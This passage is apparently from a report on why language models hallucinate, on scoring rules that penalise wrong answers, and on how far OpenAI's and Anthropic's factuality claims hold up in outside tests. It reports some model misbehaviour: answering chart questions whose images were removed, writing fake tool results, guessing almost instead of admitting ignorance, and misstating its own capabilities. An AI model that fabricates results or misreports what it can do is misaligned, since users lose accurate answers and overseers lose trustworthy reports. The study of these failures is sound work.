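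For example, a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the mixture, so its error rate is 50%. V/E is 1/364, and δ is zero because the sorter accepts nothing. The inequality therefore implies that at least 99.7% of the model's dates will be false. A random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

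Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Pre-training tends to keep δ small because it penalises a model for giving low probability to the training text. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down would reduce that penalty, and training would normally have made that adjustment already. Later training can undo this. OpenAI's own charts for GPT-4, now an old model, show that its confidence on multiple-choice questions was close to its accuracy after pre-training but matched it less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others.

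Hallucination isn't inevitable under this theory. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. It would be badly calibrated as a model of its training text, which contains far fewer admissions of ignorance than the program's answers. δ would therefore be large, and the inequality would allow an error rate of zero.

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already linked errors to facts that appear only once in training. The newer version allows for questions and for abstentions. With N training examples and E wrong answers to each question, it says that, with at least 99% probability,

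hallucination rate ≥ share of examples whose fact appears once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If 20% of the birthdays appear once and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. The short form given earlier, in which the two shares are roughly equal, is therefore a good approximation only with a lot of data. The bound can't be raised much, because a calibrated algorithm the team describes has an error rate close to it.

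As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the Kalai–Vempala framework has no notion of truth independent of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The later paper separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real training text to push error rates higher.

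### Errors about facts that a model knows

Missing facts explain only some hallucinations. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The general inequality covers mistakes like this because it applies regardless of why the sorter fails, but the result about facts seen once doesn't cover them.

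Hu, Tong and colleagues looked for such errors systematically in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026). They paired scientists with similar careers and wrote descriptions that fit both, followed by one detail that ruled out one of them. For example, a model might have to say whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity was Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. They attribute these errors to strong associations, here between relativity and Einstein, which can override the word "not". The models had no web search, and the team also asked two separate questions to check whether each model knew the deciding facts.

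| Model and reasoning setting | Wrong choices, all questions | Wrong choices when it knew both facts | Share of wrong choices made knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 24% | 19% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6% | 3% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10% | 6% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 11% | 6% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3% | 3% | 80% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, and Gemini helped write the questions, so its lead means little. But the same kind of error appeared in every model family. Giving the models both scientists' profiles removed nearly all the errors, which suggests that they could compare the facts but often failed to recall the right one.

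Hu and colleagues made the models choose one of two names, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have abstained if allowed. In a follow-up with a small open Llama model, three standard measures of uncertainty rated a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one only 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a problem for any remedy based on confidence. A penalty for wrong answers, for example, can't do much about errors that look no different from correct answers.

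### Why ordinary marking rewards a guess

The second reason is that accuracy scores reward guessing. Suppose two models each know 70 answers out of 100 and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30 questions and scores 70%. The second guesses on all 30, gets about six right and scores about 76%, with about 24 false answers. A developer who chooses between them by accuracy will pick the second. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still gives a better expected score whenever the search fails.

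Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing a hallucination. The team argues that adding a few specialised hallucination tests wouldn't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

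Guessing raises accuracy as a matter of arithmetic, but whether this is why models guess depends on how strongly developers train and select models for these scores, which outsiders can't see. Developers also decide which scores to pursue, so any guessing that results isn't due to the tests alone.

### Setting the penalty

The proposed remedy is to take off points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If a model has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

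p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only if it is more than t confident. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at t = 0.75 it costs 3. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
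|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Conversely, if a wrong answer loses k points, a model gains on average by answering when its confidence is above k/(1 + k). AA-Omniscience's net score rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones equally, so k is 1 and the threshold is 50%. A half-point penalty would lower it to 33%. For SimpleQA's F-score, the threshold is half the model's current score, so a model with an F-score of 50% gains by answering any question it has more than a 25% chance of getting right.

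Some human exams already work this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Candidates know the penalty in advance. Kalai and colleagues want the same for language models, because one model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers, which they call behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers across several thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

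### What happens when the prompt states the penalty

Models tested so far don't adjust well to penalties for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models, leading ones at the time, on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which was as high as 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only when a model is more than 99% confident.

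Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, which tested ten models, mostly small or inexpensive ones. The researchers also asked each model how confident it was, then applied the threshold themselves by discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low. With penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised every model's score, but all ten still scored below zero, the score a program would get by always abstaining. The stated confidence was often far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 84 points.

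In other experiments, models abstained more as the threshold rose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found this in Google's open Gemma 3 27B, though the model's confidence had only about two thirds of the weight it should have had against the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports the same pattern for the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' own case study, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four did worse than if they had always abstained.

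More abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the rule. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 factual questions. Half the prompts included a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
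| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line greatly changed the models' behaviour, but raising the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at higher thresholds, the opposite of what the rule calls for. An evaluator who tried only one threshold could easily have mistaken the effect of the wording for caution. Moon's models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, but larger models of up to 32 billion, tested in a side experiment, also barely responded to the threshold. The case study suggests that frontier models may do better.

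### Training models to abstain

These experiments changed the instructions given to models that were already trained. Kalai and colleagues' claim is about what happens when developers train and choose models using a different scoring rule, so experiments that change the training test it more directly.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The results for Qwen3.5-4B on hard mathematics problems show both the benefit and the price:

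| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11% | About 0% |
| 1 | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 3% | 34% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by only about one per hundred problems. A penalty of 10 removed a few more wrong answers but also another 25 right ones. On logic puzzles, a different small model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain every time. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but on only about 10% of them later.

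Changing the reward can change behaviour, at least when a program can check the answers, but it is harder to train one model to obey whatever threshold a user states. The model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained responded only weakly to the stated penalty. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not been trained on and at which it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding the same sentence still undid its caution.

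Another approach leaves the model unchanged and has separate software decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with retraining, using Qwen3-14B. Retraining the model on 504 questions, a small amount of training, gave no consistent gain. A separately trained checker did better than a simple confidence filter on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The checker showed answers to 31% of the questions, compared with 20% for the filter, and 15% of those answers were wrong, compared with 23%. On a second set of questions, the checker again beat the filter but scored lower than abstaining on every question would have.

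Moon's filter had a similar weakness. When Moon tuned and tested it on the same mixture of questions, it answered fewer of them as the threshold rose, as it should: 46% at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon tuned it on trivia and applied it to questions about less popular subjects, it scored lower at the 75% threshold than it would have by never answering, so 80% confidence on one kind of question may mean a much lower chance of being right on another.

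### The cost of refusing and the choice of threshold

A refusal can also harm someone who needs an answer, yet the proposed rule scores "I don't know" as neutral. The model trained with a penalty of 10 gave about 26 fewer right answers and nine fewer wrong ones per hundred problems. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right one does good.

One way to recover correct answers lost to abstention is to choose a lower threshold where mistakes do little harm. Another is to try something else when a model abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each problem to a very cautious model first and, if it abstained, to less cautious ones in turn. This got 90% of the mathematics problems right with an average of 1.6 attempts. But the last model in the chain was trained with no penalty for wrong answers and almost never abstains, so the chain gives up much of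 the protection against errors, and most of the remaining 10% were probably wrong answers rather than abstentions.

Any particular threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. A wrong drug dose calls for a different penalty from a wrong answer in a pub quiz, and a single penalty treats a date that is off by a day the same as an invented court case. Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, and that matching penalties to real harm would be impractical because harm depends on the user and the task. They argue that a stated threshold can be arbitrary, or even random, and still be fair, since every model faces the same known rule. This argument depends on models' ability to follow a stated rule, which the experiments above put in doubt.

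The most serious doubt is whether new scoring rules would change the models people use. The failures with stated penalties don't settle this, because one would expect them if years of training for accuracy had taught models to answer regardless. The training experiments show that a different reward can teach models to behave differently, but they used small models, narrow tasks and rewards applied directly in training. None shows a developer changing a frontier model because a public leaderboard changed its scoring.

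### How far practice has moved

Artificial Analysis has gone some way towards the proposal. Jackson and colleagues cite the argument as a reason for AA-Omniscience's penalty. In its main index, Artificial Analysis counts the hallucination rate (5%) separately from accuracy (10%), which creates an odd incentive. If a is accuracy and h the hallucination rate, both as fractions, replacing an abstention with an answer raises the expected index score only when the chance of being right is above

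1 / (3 − 2a − h).

That threshold is 50% for Gemini 4 Argon, the same as under the net score, and about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. For Claude Fable 5.2 it is 118%, which no answer can reach. Fable 5.2 gets so many questions right that each further right answer noticeably shrinks the group of questions over which the index calculates its hallucination rate. If it turned one abstention in a hundred questions into a right answer, its combined contribution would fall from about 10.04 points to 10.00. The drop is tiny, but the model would lose points for improving, which a plain penalty for each wrong answer would avoid.

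Kalai and colleagues also asked for a stated confidence threshold and for changes to mainstream tests, but the index includes neither. AA-Omniscience's instructions encourage a model to abstain when unsure but don't specify how confident it should be before answering. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, makes up a tenth of the index and gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know".

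## Did OpenAI's claims of fewer hallucinations hold up in outside tests?

OpenAI has announced fewer factual errors at nearly every major release since GPT-5 in August 2025. In outside tests, its models do generally give fewer wrong answers than they used to. The size of the improvements can't be confirmed, because OpenAI measures most of them on private conversations and has changed its method several times. Until September 2026, the main outside test also showed that when OpenAI's models didn't know an answer, they nearly always gave one anyway, a fault that didn't appear in OpenAI's own figures.

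### PersonQA and the step back with o3

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, its in-house set of questions about publicly known facts about people. OpenAI's system card for the two models gives an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each. If both figures are shares of all questions, as they are in the company's SimpleQA results, the models declined to answer the rest, and the last two columns can be calculated from these figures.

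| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, out of answers given | Wrong, out of everything not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct ones and more false ones. o3's results fit this explanation. Per hundred questions, it attempted 29 more than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. The smaller o4-mini gave fewer right answers than o1 and three times as many wrong ones.

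OpenAI did not release the PersonQA questions, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test. PersonQA is also missing from the hallucination results for GPT-5 four months later, so the public can't tell whether GPT-5 reversed the setback on that test.

### GPT-5 on ChatGPT traffic

For GPT-5, OpenAI measured errors on something closer to everyday use. It took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, had each model answer them with web browsing switched on, and passed the answers to a grading model that could also search the web. The grader picked out factual claims and marked minor and major errors. OpenAI published these results:

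| Model | Claims with a minor or major error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main (the fast model) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 Thinking's rate of false claims was 65% lower than o3's, and its rate of answers with a major error was 78% lower. A model can cut its errors by saying less, so the last column shows the number of correct claims per answer. GPT-5 Thinking gave only slightly fewer than o3, so brevity explains little of its gain. Brevity may explain more of the fast model's gain, because that model gave 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o.

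One error column gives the share of claims that were false, and the other gives the share of answers with a major error. GPT-5 Thinking made roughly one false claim for every three answers (7.2 correct claims per answer at a 4.5% error rate imply about 0.34 false ones), yet fewer than one answer in 20 had a major error. Most of its errors must therefore have been minor, or several must have occurred in the same answer.

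OpenAI also had people check claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When the company looked at the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Still, 25% disagreement is large compared with a measured rate of 4.5%, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the comparison between models. The same grader marked every model, so its mistakes should affect them all in a similar way.

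OpenAI ran a second test on public prompts from LongFact and FActScore, with o3 as the grader. GPT-5 Thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with browsing on or off. Because o3 also graded its own answers, any bias towards them would have made GPT-5 Thinking's lead look smaller.

The improvement was much smaller on short questions. On SimpleQA without search, GPT-5 Thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, against 54% and 46% for o3. Haas and colleagues at Google found the two models within a point of each other in accuracy on their cleaned version of SimpleQA. GPT-5 apparently hadn't learned many more facts than o3. It may have done better in long answers because a model can leave a doubtful detail out of an essay but must either answer a short question or abstain. GPT-5's 81% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience showed that it was poor at abstaining.

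After an update in October 2025, GPT-5 got 52% of SimpleQA questions wrong, up from 49%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI then left SimpleQA out of the hallucination results for GPT-5.2.

### GPT-5.2 and the shifting baseline

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it claimed that the Thinking version's answers contained errors 30% less often than GPT-5.1's, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work*. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) made a more modest claim, that GPT-5.2 Thinking performed on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

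The card presents its main results as charts. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows* gives figures from those charts, and the table lists them alongside OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5.

| Model and date of the results | False claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
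| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If Aigazine's figures are right, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of false claims fell by three quarters in four months, while its share of answers with a major error rose by half. OpenAI described the prompts both times as representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The company may have drawn new prompts, changed the grader or tested a later version of GPT-5. Whatever the cause, the two sets of results aren't comparable. Comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5's launch figures would show an 82% fall in false claims and a 21% rise in answers with a major error.

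The December rows can at least be compared with each other. GPT-5.2's rate of 5.8% is 34% lower than GPT-5.1's 8.8%, close to the launch claim of "30% fewer". But GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2's rate is only 21% lower than GPT-5's. Mashable's figures, quoted by stephenvantran (2025) in *GPT-5.2*, show a smaller fall of 14%, from 12.7% for GPT-5.1 to 10.9% for GPT-5.2, apparently without browsing. The launch claim was therefore fair for the December comparison with GPT-5.1 but generous for the release as a whole.

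One result in the same card got worse. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and checked whether the model answered anyway. GPT-5.1 Thinking did so 34% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 54%. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 answered 89% of the time. OpenAI says this happened because the model put following the instruction ahead of saying that the image was missing.

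OpenAI reported a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five fields, including legal and regulatory questions. HalluHard, the outside test of cited claims, found a 36% rate for the same model with search on legal cases. OpenAI's grader checked for factual errors in answers to typical requests, whereas HalluHard used harder questions and also counted true statements with wrong citations as failures. HalluHard's result is therefore more relevant to lawyers who need the citations.

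### Conversations that users had flagged

By March 2026 OpenAI was instead measuring improvement on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a factual error. In its launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the company said that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers 18% less likely to contain any error. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no hallucination test among its baseline safety evaluations, so the launch post was the main evidence.

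A test built from old failures tends to favour a new model. Suppose two models are equally accurate and each gets ten questions out of a hundred wrong, but not the same ten. On a test made up of the ten questions the old model missed, the old model gets all ten wrong and the new one probably misses about one, so the new model appears to make 90% fewer errors. The real effect should be much smaller, because the flagged conversations come from users of several earlier models and an old model won't always repeat a mistake. The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT 5.5* that the method should in theory give any new model a small edge. Flagged conversations also leave out the errors that users didn't notice, which may be more dangerous.

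For GPT-5.5 in April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) again used conversations flagged for an earlier model's errors. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often. The first figure probably means that each claim was 23% less likely to be false, because a literal 23% increase would exceed 100% if more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct. OpenAI says the two figures differ because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer. About a quarter more claims would explain the difference, because 0.77 × 1.26 ≈ 0.97.

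OpenAI also replayed representative ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 to look for deceptive behaviour. The replays suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. The company suspects that the way it strips personal details from conversations caused false alarms, so this is weak evidence that the model got worse. Still, it shows that a gain on flagged conversations may not carry over to ordinary ones.

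GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model in May. OpenAI reported that it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*). In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes a third set, drawn from fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, and warns that none of the values reflect how often errors occur in normal use. The headline figure of over 50% therefore applies only to the high-stakes prompts, where the gain was largest.

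OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a reported improvement depends on which models are compared. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the model made "slightly fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.5. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that a separate version of GPT-5.6 Sol, made for ChatGPT, had roughly 60% lower error rates on all three prompt sets than GPT-5.5 Instant, a weaker model than GPT-5.5.

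### How errors can fall while the hallucination rate stays near 90%

During these months, AA-Omniscience results seemed to contradict OpenAI's claims. Aigazine headlined its report on GPT-5.4 *OpenAI GPT-5.4 Shows 50% Knowledge Accuracy but 89% Hallucination Rate*. For GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, Jackson and colleagues list an accuracy of 57%, then the highest of any model, and a net score of 20. The model therefore answered 37% of questions wrongly (57 − 20). Its hallucination rate was 86%, which is that 37% divided by the 43% of questions it did not answer correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort had a hallucination rate of 92%.

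These rates cover only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Multiplying them by that share gives wrong answers out of all questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong, out of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | About 50% | About 45% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 57% | 37% | 86% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, wrong answers fell by a quarter while the hallucination rate rose by five percentage points. The newer model could answer more questions correctly, which left fewer to guess at, but it guessed on nearly all of those. The hallucination rate reflects this tendency to guess, whereas OpenAI's measure mostly reflects the drop in wrong answers.

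The results also agree roughly in size when compared on a similar basis. OpenAI measures the share of claims that are false, and the nearest equivalent on AA-Omniscience is wrong answers as a share of correct and wrong answers combined. That share fell from about 47% for GPT-5.4 to 39% for GPT-5.5, a relative drop of about 17%, compared with OpenAI's figure of 23% for the same pair. The match may be partly luck, because AA-Omniscience used obscure questions without search while OpenAI used real conversations, but it is the best outside support for any of the claims made between GPT-5 and GPT-6.

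GPT-5.6 Sol could also make fewer errors than GPT-5.5 despite its 92% rate. Suppose GPT-5.5 is asked for 1,000 facts in ordinary use, gets 950 right, and gives a false answer for 86% of the other 50, or 43 false answers. If Sol gets 975 right and gives a false answer for 92% of the other 25, it gives 23. On AA-Omniscience itself, Sol would need to answer about 60% of questions correctly to give no more wrong answers than GPT-5.5. Part of the rise from 86% to 92% may come from the different effort settings, or from the new grader that Artificial Analysis introduced in August.

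The high rate is still a problem for people who ask about obscure subjects without search, which is the situation AA-Omniscience tests. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol would rarely have answered "I don't know".

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports hallucination results only on conversations in which a user had flagged an error. It uses the same two metrics as for GPT-5.6, which measure whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. For example, if a user had corrected ChatGPT about the year a bridge opened, a new answer with the right year but the wrong architect would fail the first metric and pass the second.

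Repeats of flagged errors can fall much more than errors overall. Suppose that in 100 flagged conversations an old model makes some error in 60 and repeats the flagged one in 40, while its successor makes some error in 57 and repeats the flagged one in 25. Repeats have fallen by more than a third, but answers whose only errors are different ones have risen from 20 to 32. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were broadly similar, with slightly fewer errors overall and significantly fewer repeats. OpenAI reports that Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than Sol and significantly fewer repeats, with the largest gains at very low reasoning settings.

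OpenAI warns that the absolute rates don't describe normal use. It chose conversations in which an earlier model had failed, so errors are more common in them than in ordinary conversations. The relative improvement may not carry over to normal use either, since ordinary conversations contain many easy questions on which models already make few errors.

The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark", with 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures almost certainly measure misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, such as saying it can send an email when it can't, rather than factual errors such as wrong dates. The row is in the alignment section, where the text describes an evaluation of such claims and reports that Astra was three times less likely to make them.

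This time the outside test clearly showed a drop too. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, both at maximum effort. Accuracy rose by four points, so Astra didn't lower its rate by giving fewer right answers overall. If Sol's accuracy was between 40% and 60%, Astra gave about half as many wrong answers as Sol. For example, if Sol answered 55 of every hundred questions correctly, it would have given wrong answers to 41 of the other 45 (0.92 × 45), and Astra to 21 of the 41 it didn't get right (0.51 × 41).

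At 51%, Astra still gave a wrong answer to about half of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' results also agree with OpenAI's only in direction. OpenAI's gains were largest at low reasoning settings, while Artificial Analysis' figures are for the highest.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, and Astra's result doesn't show how they perform. Their scores on the current version of AA-Omniscience wouldn't be comparable with the 51% either, because Artificial Analysis replaced many of the questions in October. On the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate.

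### What outsiders can check

OpenAI changed at least one part of its measure at nearly every release:

| Release | Prompts | What counted as a flawed answer | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT use | A major error | o3 and GPT-4o |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative of ChatGPT use | A major error | GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Flagged by users | Any error | GPT-5.2 |
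| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Flagged by users | Any error | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Fact-heavy, flagged and high-stakes | Any error | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Flagged by users | Any error, or a repeat of the flagged one | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, August 2026 | Fact-heavy, flagged and high-stakes | Any error | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | Any error, or a repeat of the flagged one | GPT-5.6 Sol |

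Some of these changes have good reasons. If a model makes a serious mistake in only a few percent of ordinary answers, a company needs a very large sample to detect further progress, and differences appear sooner with harder prompts. But each change makes it harder to compare new results with earlier ones. The reported reductions in false claims, 33% with GPT-5.4 and 23% with GPT-5.5, combine to 48% fewer than GPT-5.2 (0.67 × 0.77 = 0.52) only if both tests used the same conversations and the same version of GPT-5.4, and an outsider can verify neither. Nothing connects the results from the flagged conversations of 2026 to those from the representative conversations of 2025.

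OpenAI could keep its results comparable across releases by running both the old and new measures for one release, as statistical offices do when they revise a price index. It already replays representative conversations to forecast how often a new model will break its content rules, and it could presumably estimate ordinary factual errors the same way.

OpenAI can't simply publish users' private conversations, so outsiders can't see how it chose them, whether the grader marked them correctly, or whether similar conversations were in the new model's training data. Outsiders can rerun LongFact, FActScore and SimpleQA, which are public. OpenAI published its grading instructions for the first two with GPT-5, so anyone willing to pay for the computing could test GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra in the same way. But OpenAI notes in its announcement of Astra that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chats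 differs slightly from the one in the API, so an evaluator who used the API to check August's claim of 60% fewer errors would have been testing a slightly different model.

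## Did the factuality claims of Anthropic, Google and xAI hold up in outside tests?

Outside tests support what Anthropic and Google reported about how many facts their models know. They also showed that several of these models guessed on most of the questions they couldn't answer. Anthropic disclosed this weakness in its system cards, but Google's headline figure for Gemini 3 Pro didn't reflect it. The improvement xAI announced for Grok 4.1 has much weaker support because xAI measured it itself.

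### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms that differ only in their filters. Fable is for general use, and Mythos, which has fewer filters, is for vetted organisations. Anthropic's cards report hallucination results for Mythos, but outsiders mostly test Fable. As *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out, nobody could independently evaluate Mythos 5, because Anthropic didn't release it to the public.

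The cards treat several kinds of error separately. To test factual recall, Anthropic asks a model questions without giving it web search and counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it used four question sets: SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience, a hard internal set called 100Q-Hard, and ECLeKTic, a multilingual set from Google. Google based each ECLeKTic question on a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of 12 languages, then translated the question into the other 11. A model that learned a fact from an Indonesian article may therefore have to recall it in Hebrew.

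Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a small group of partners in April 2026, had the highest net scores of any Claude model up to then. Anthropic took this as a sign of better calibration, but a net score also rises when a model answers more questions correctly, even if it never abstains. If two models each answer all 100 questions on a test, one that gets 60 right has a net score of 20 and one that gets 40 right has a net score of −20.

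*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview got 60.1% of the 100Q-Hard questions right and was unsure on 12.9%. It got the remaining 27% wrong, which is about two thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right, so the new model knew more, but these figures don't show that it was good at recognising what it didn't know.

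In the false-premise test, Anthropic asks about things that don't exist, such as made-up theories, and words each question both directly and indirectly. To take an invented example, the direct question could be "Does the Harlow-Venn effect exist?" and the indirect one "How do engineers usually apply the Harlow-Venn effect?" A model that rejects the effect when asked directly but explains its uses when asked indirectly has failed to correct a premise despite having the knowledge to do so. In June, Opus 4.8 rejected false premises most consistently, followed by Mythos 5.

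A second version of the test uses science and mathematics problems in which the user suggests a wrong answer, sometimes while pressing the model to agree. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview did about equally well, and both did better than all the Opus models in the comparison. So Mythos 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at working out the right answer despite a user's mistake, but worse at rejecting things that don't exist.

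Anthropic also tests whether a model makes things up when a tool or other input is missing. In one set of 500 prompts, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it a tool to do so. The model should say that it can't, and may suggest a command for the user to run. Anthropic found that models before Mythos Preview often wrote out fake tool results instead. In another 500 prompts, something else is missing, such as an attachment the user mentions but didn't include. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model made something up, calculated from the success rates in the June card.

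| Model | Missing tool | Missing attachment or other context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13% | 18% |

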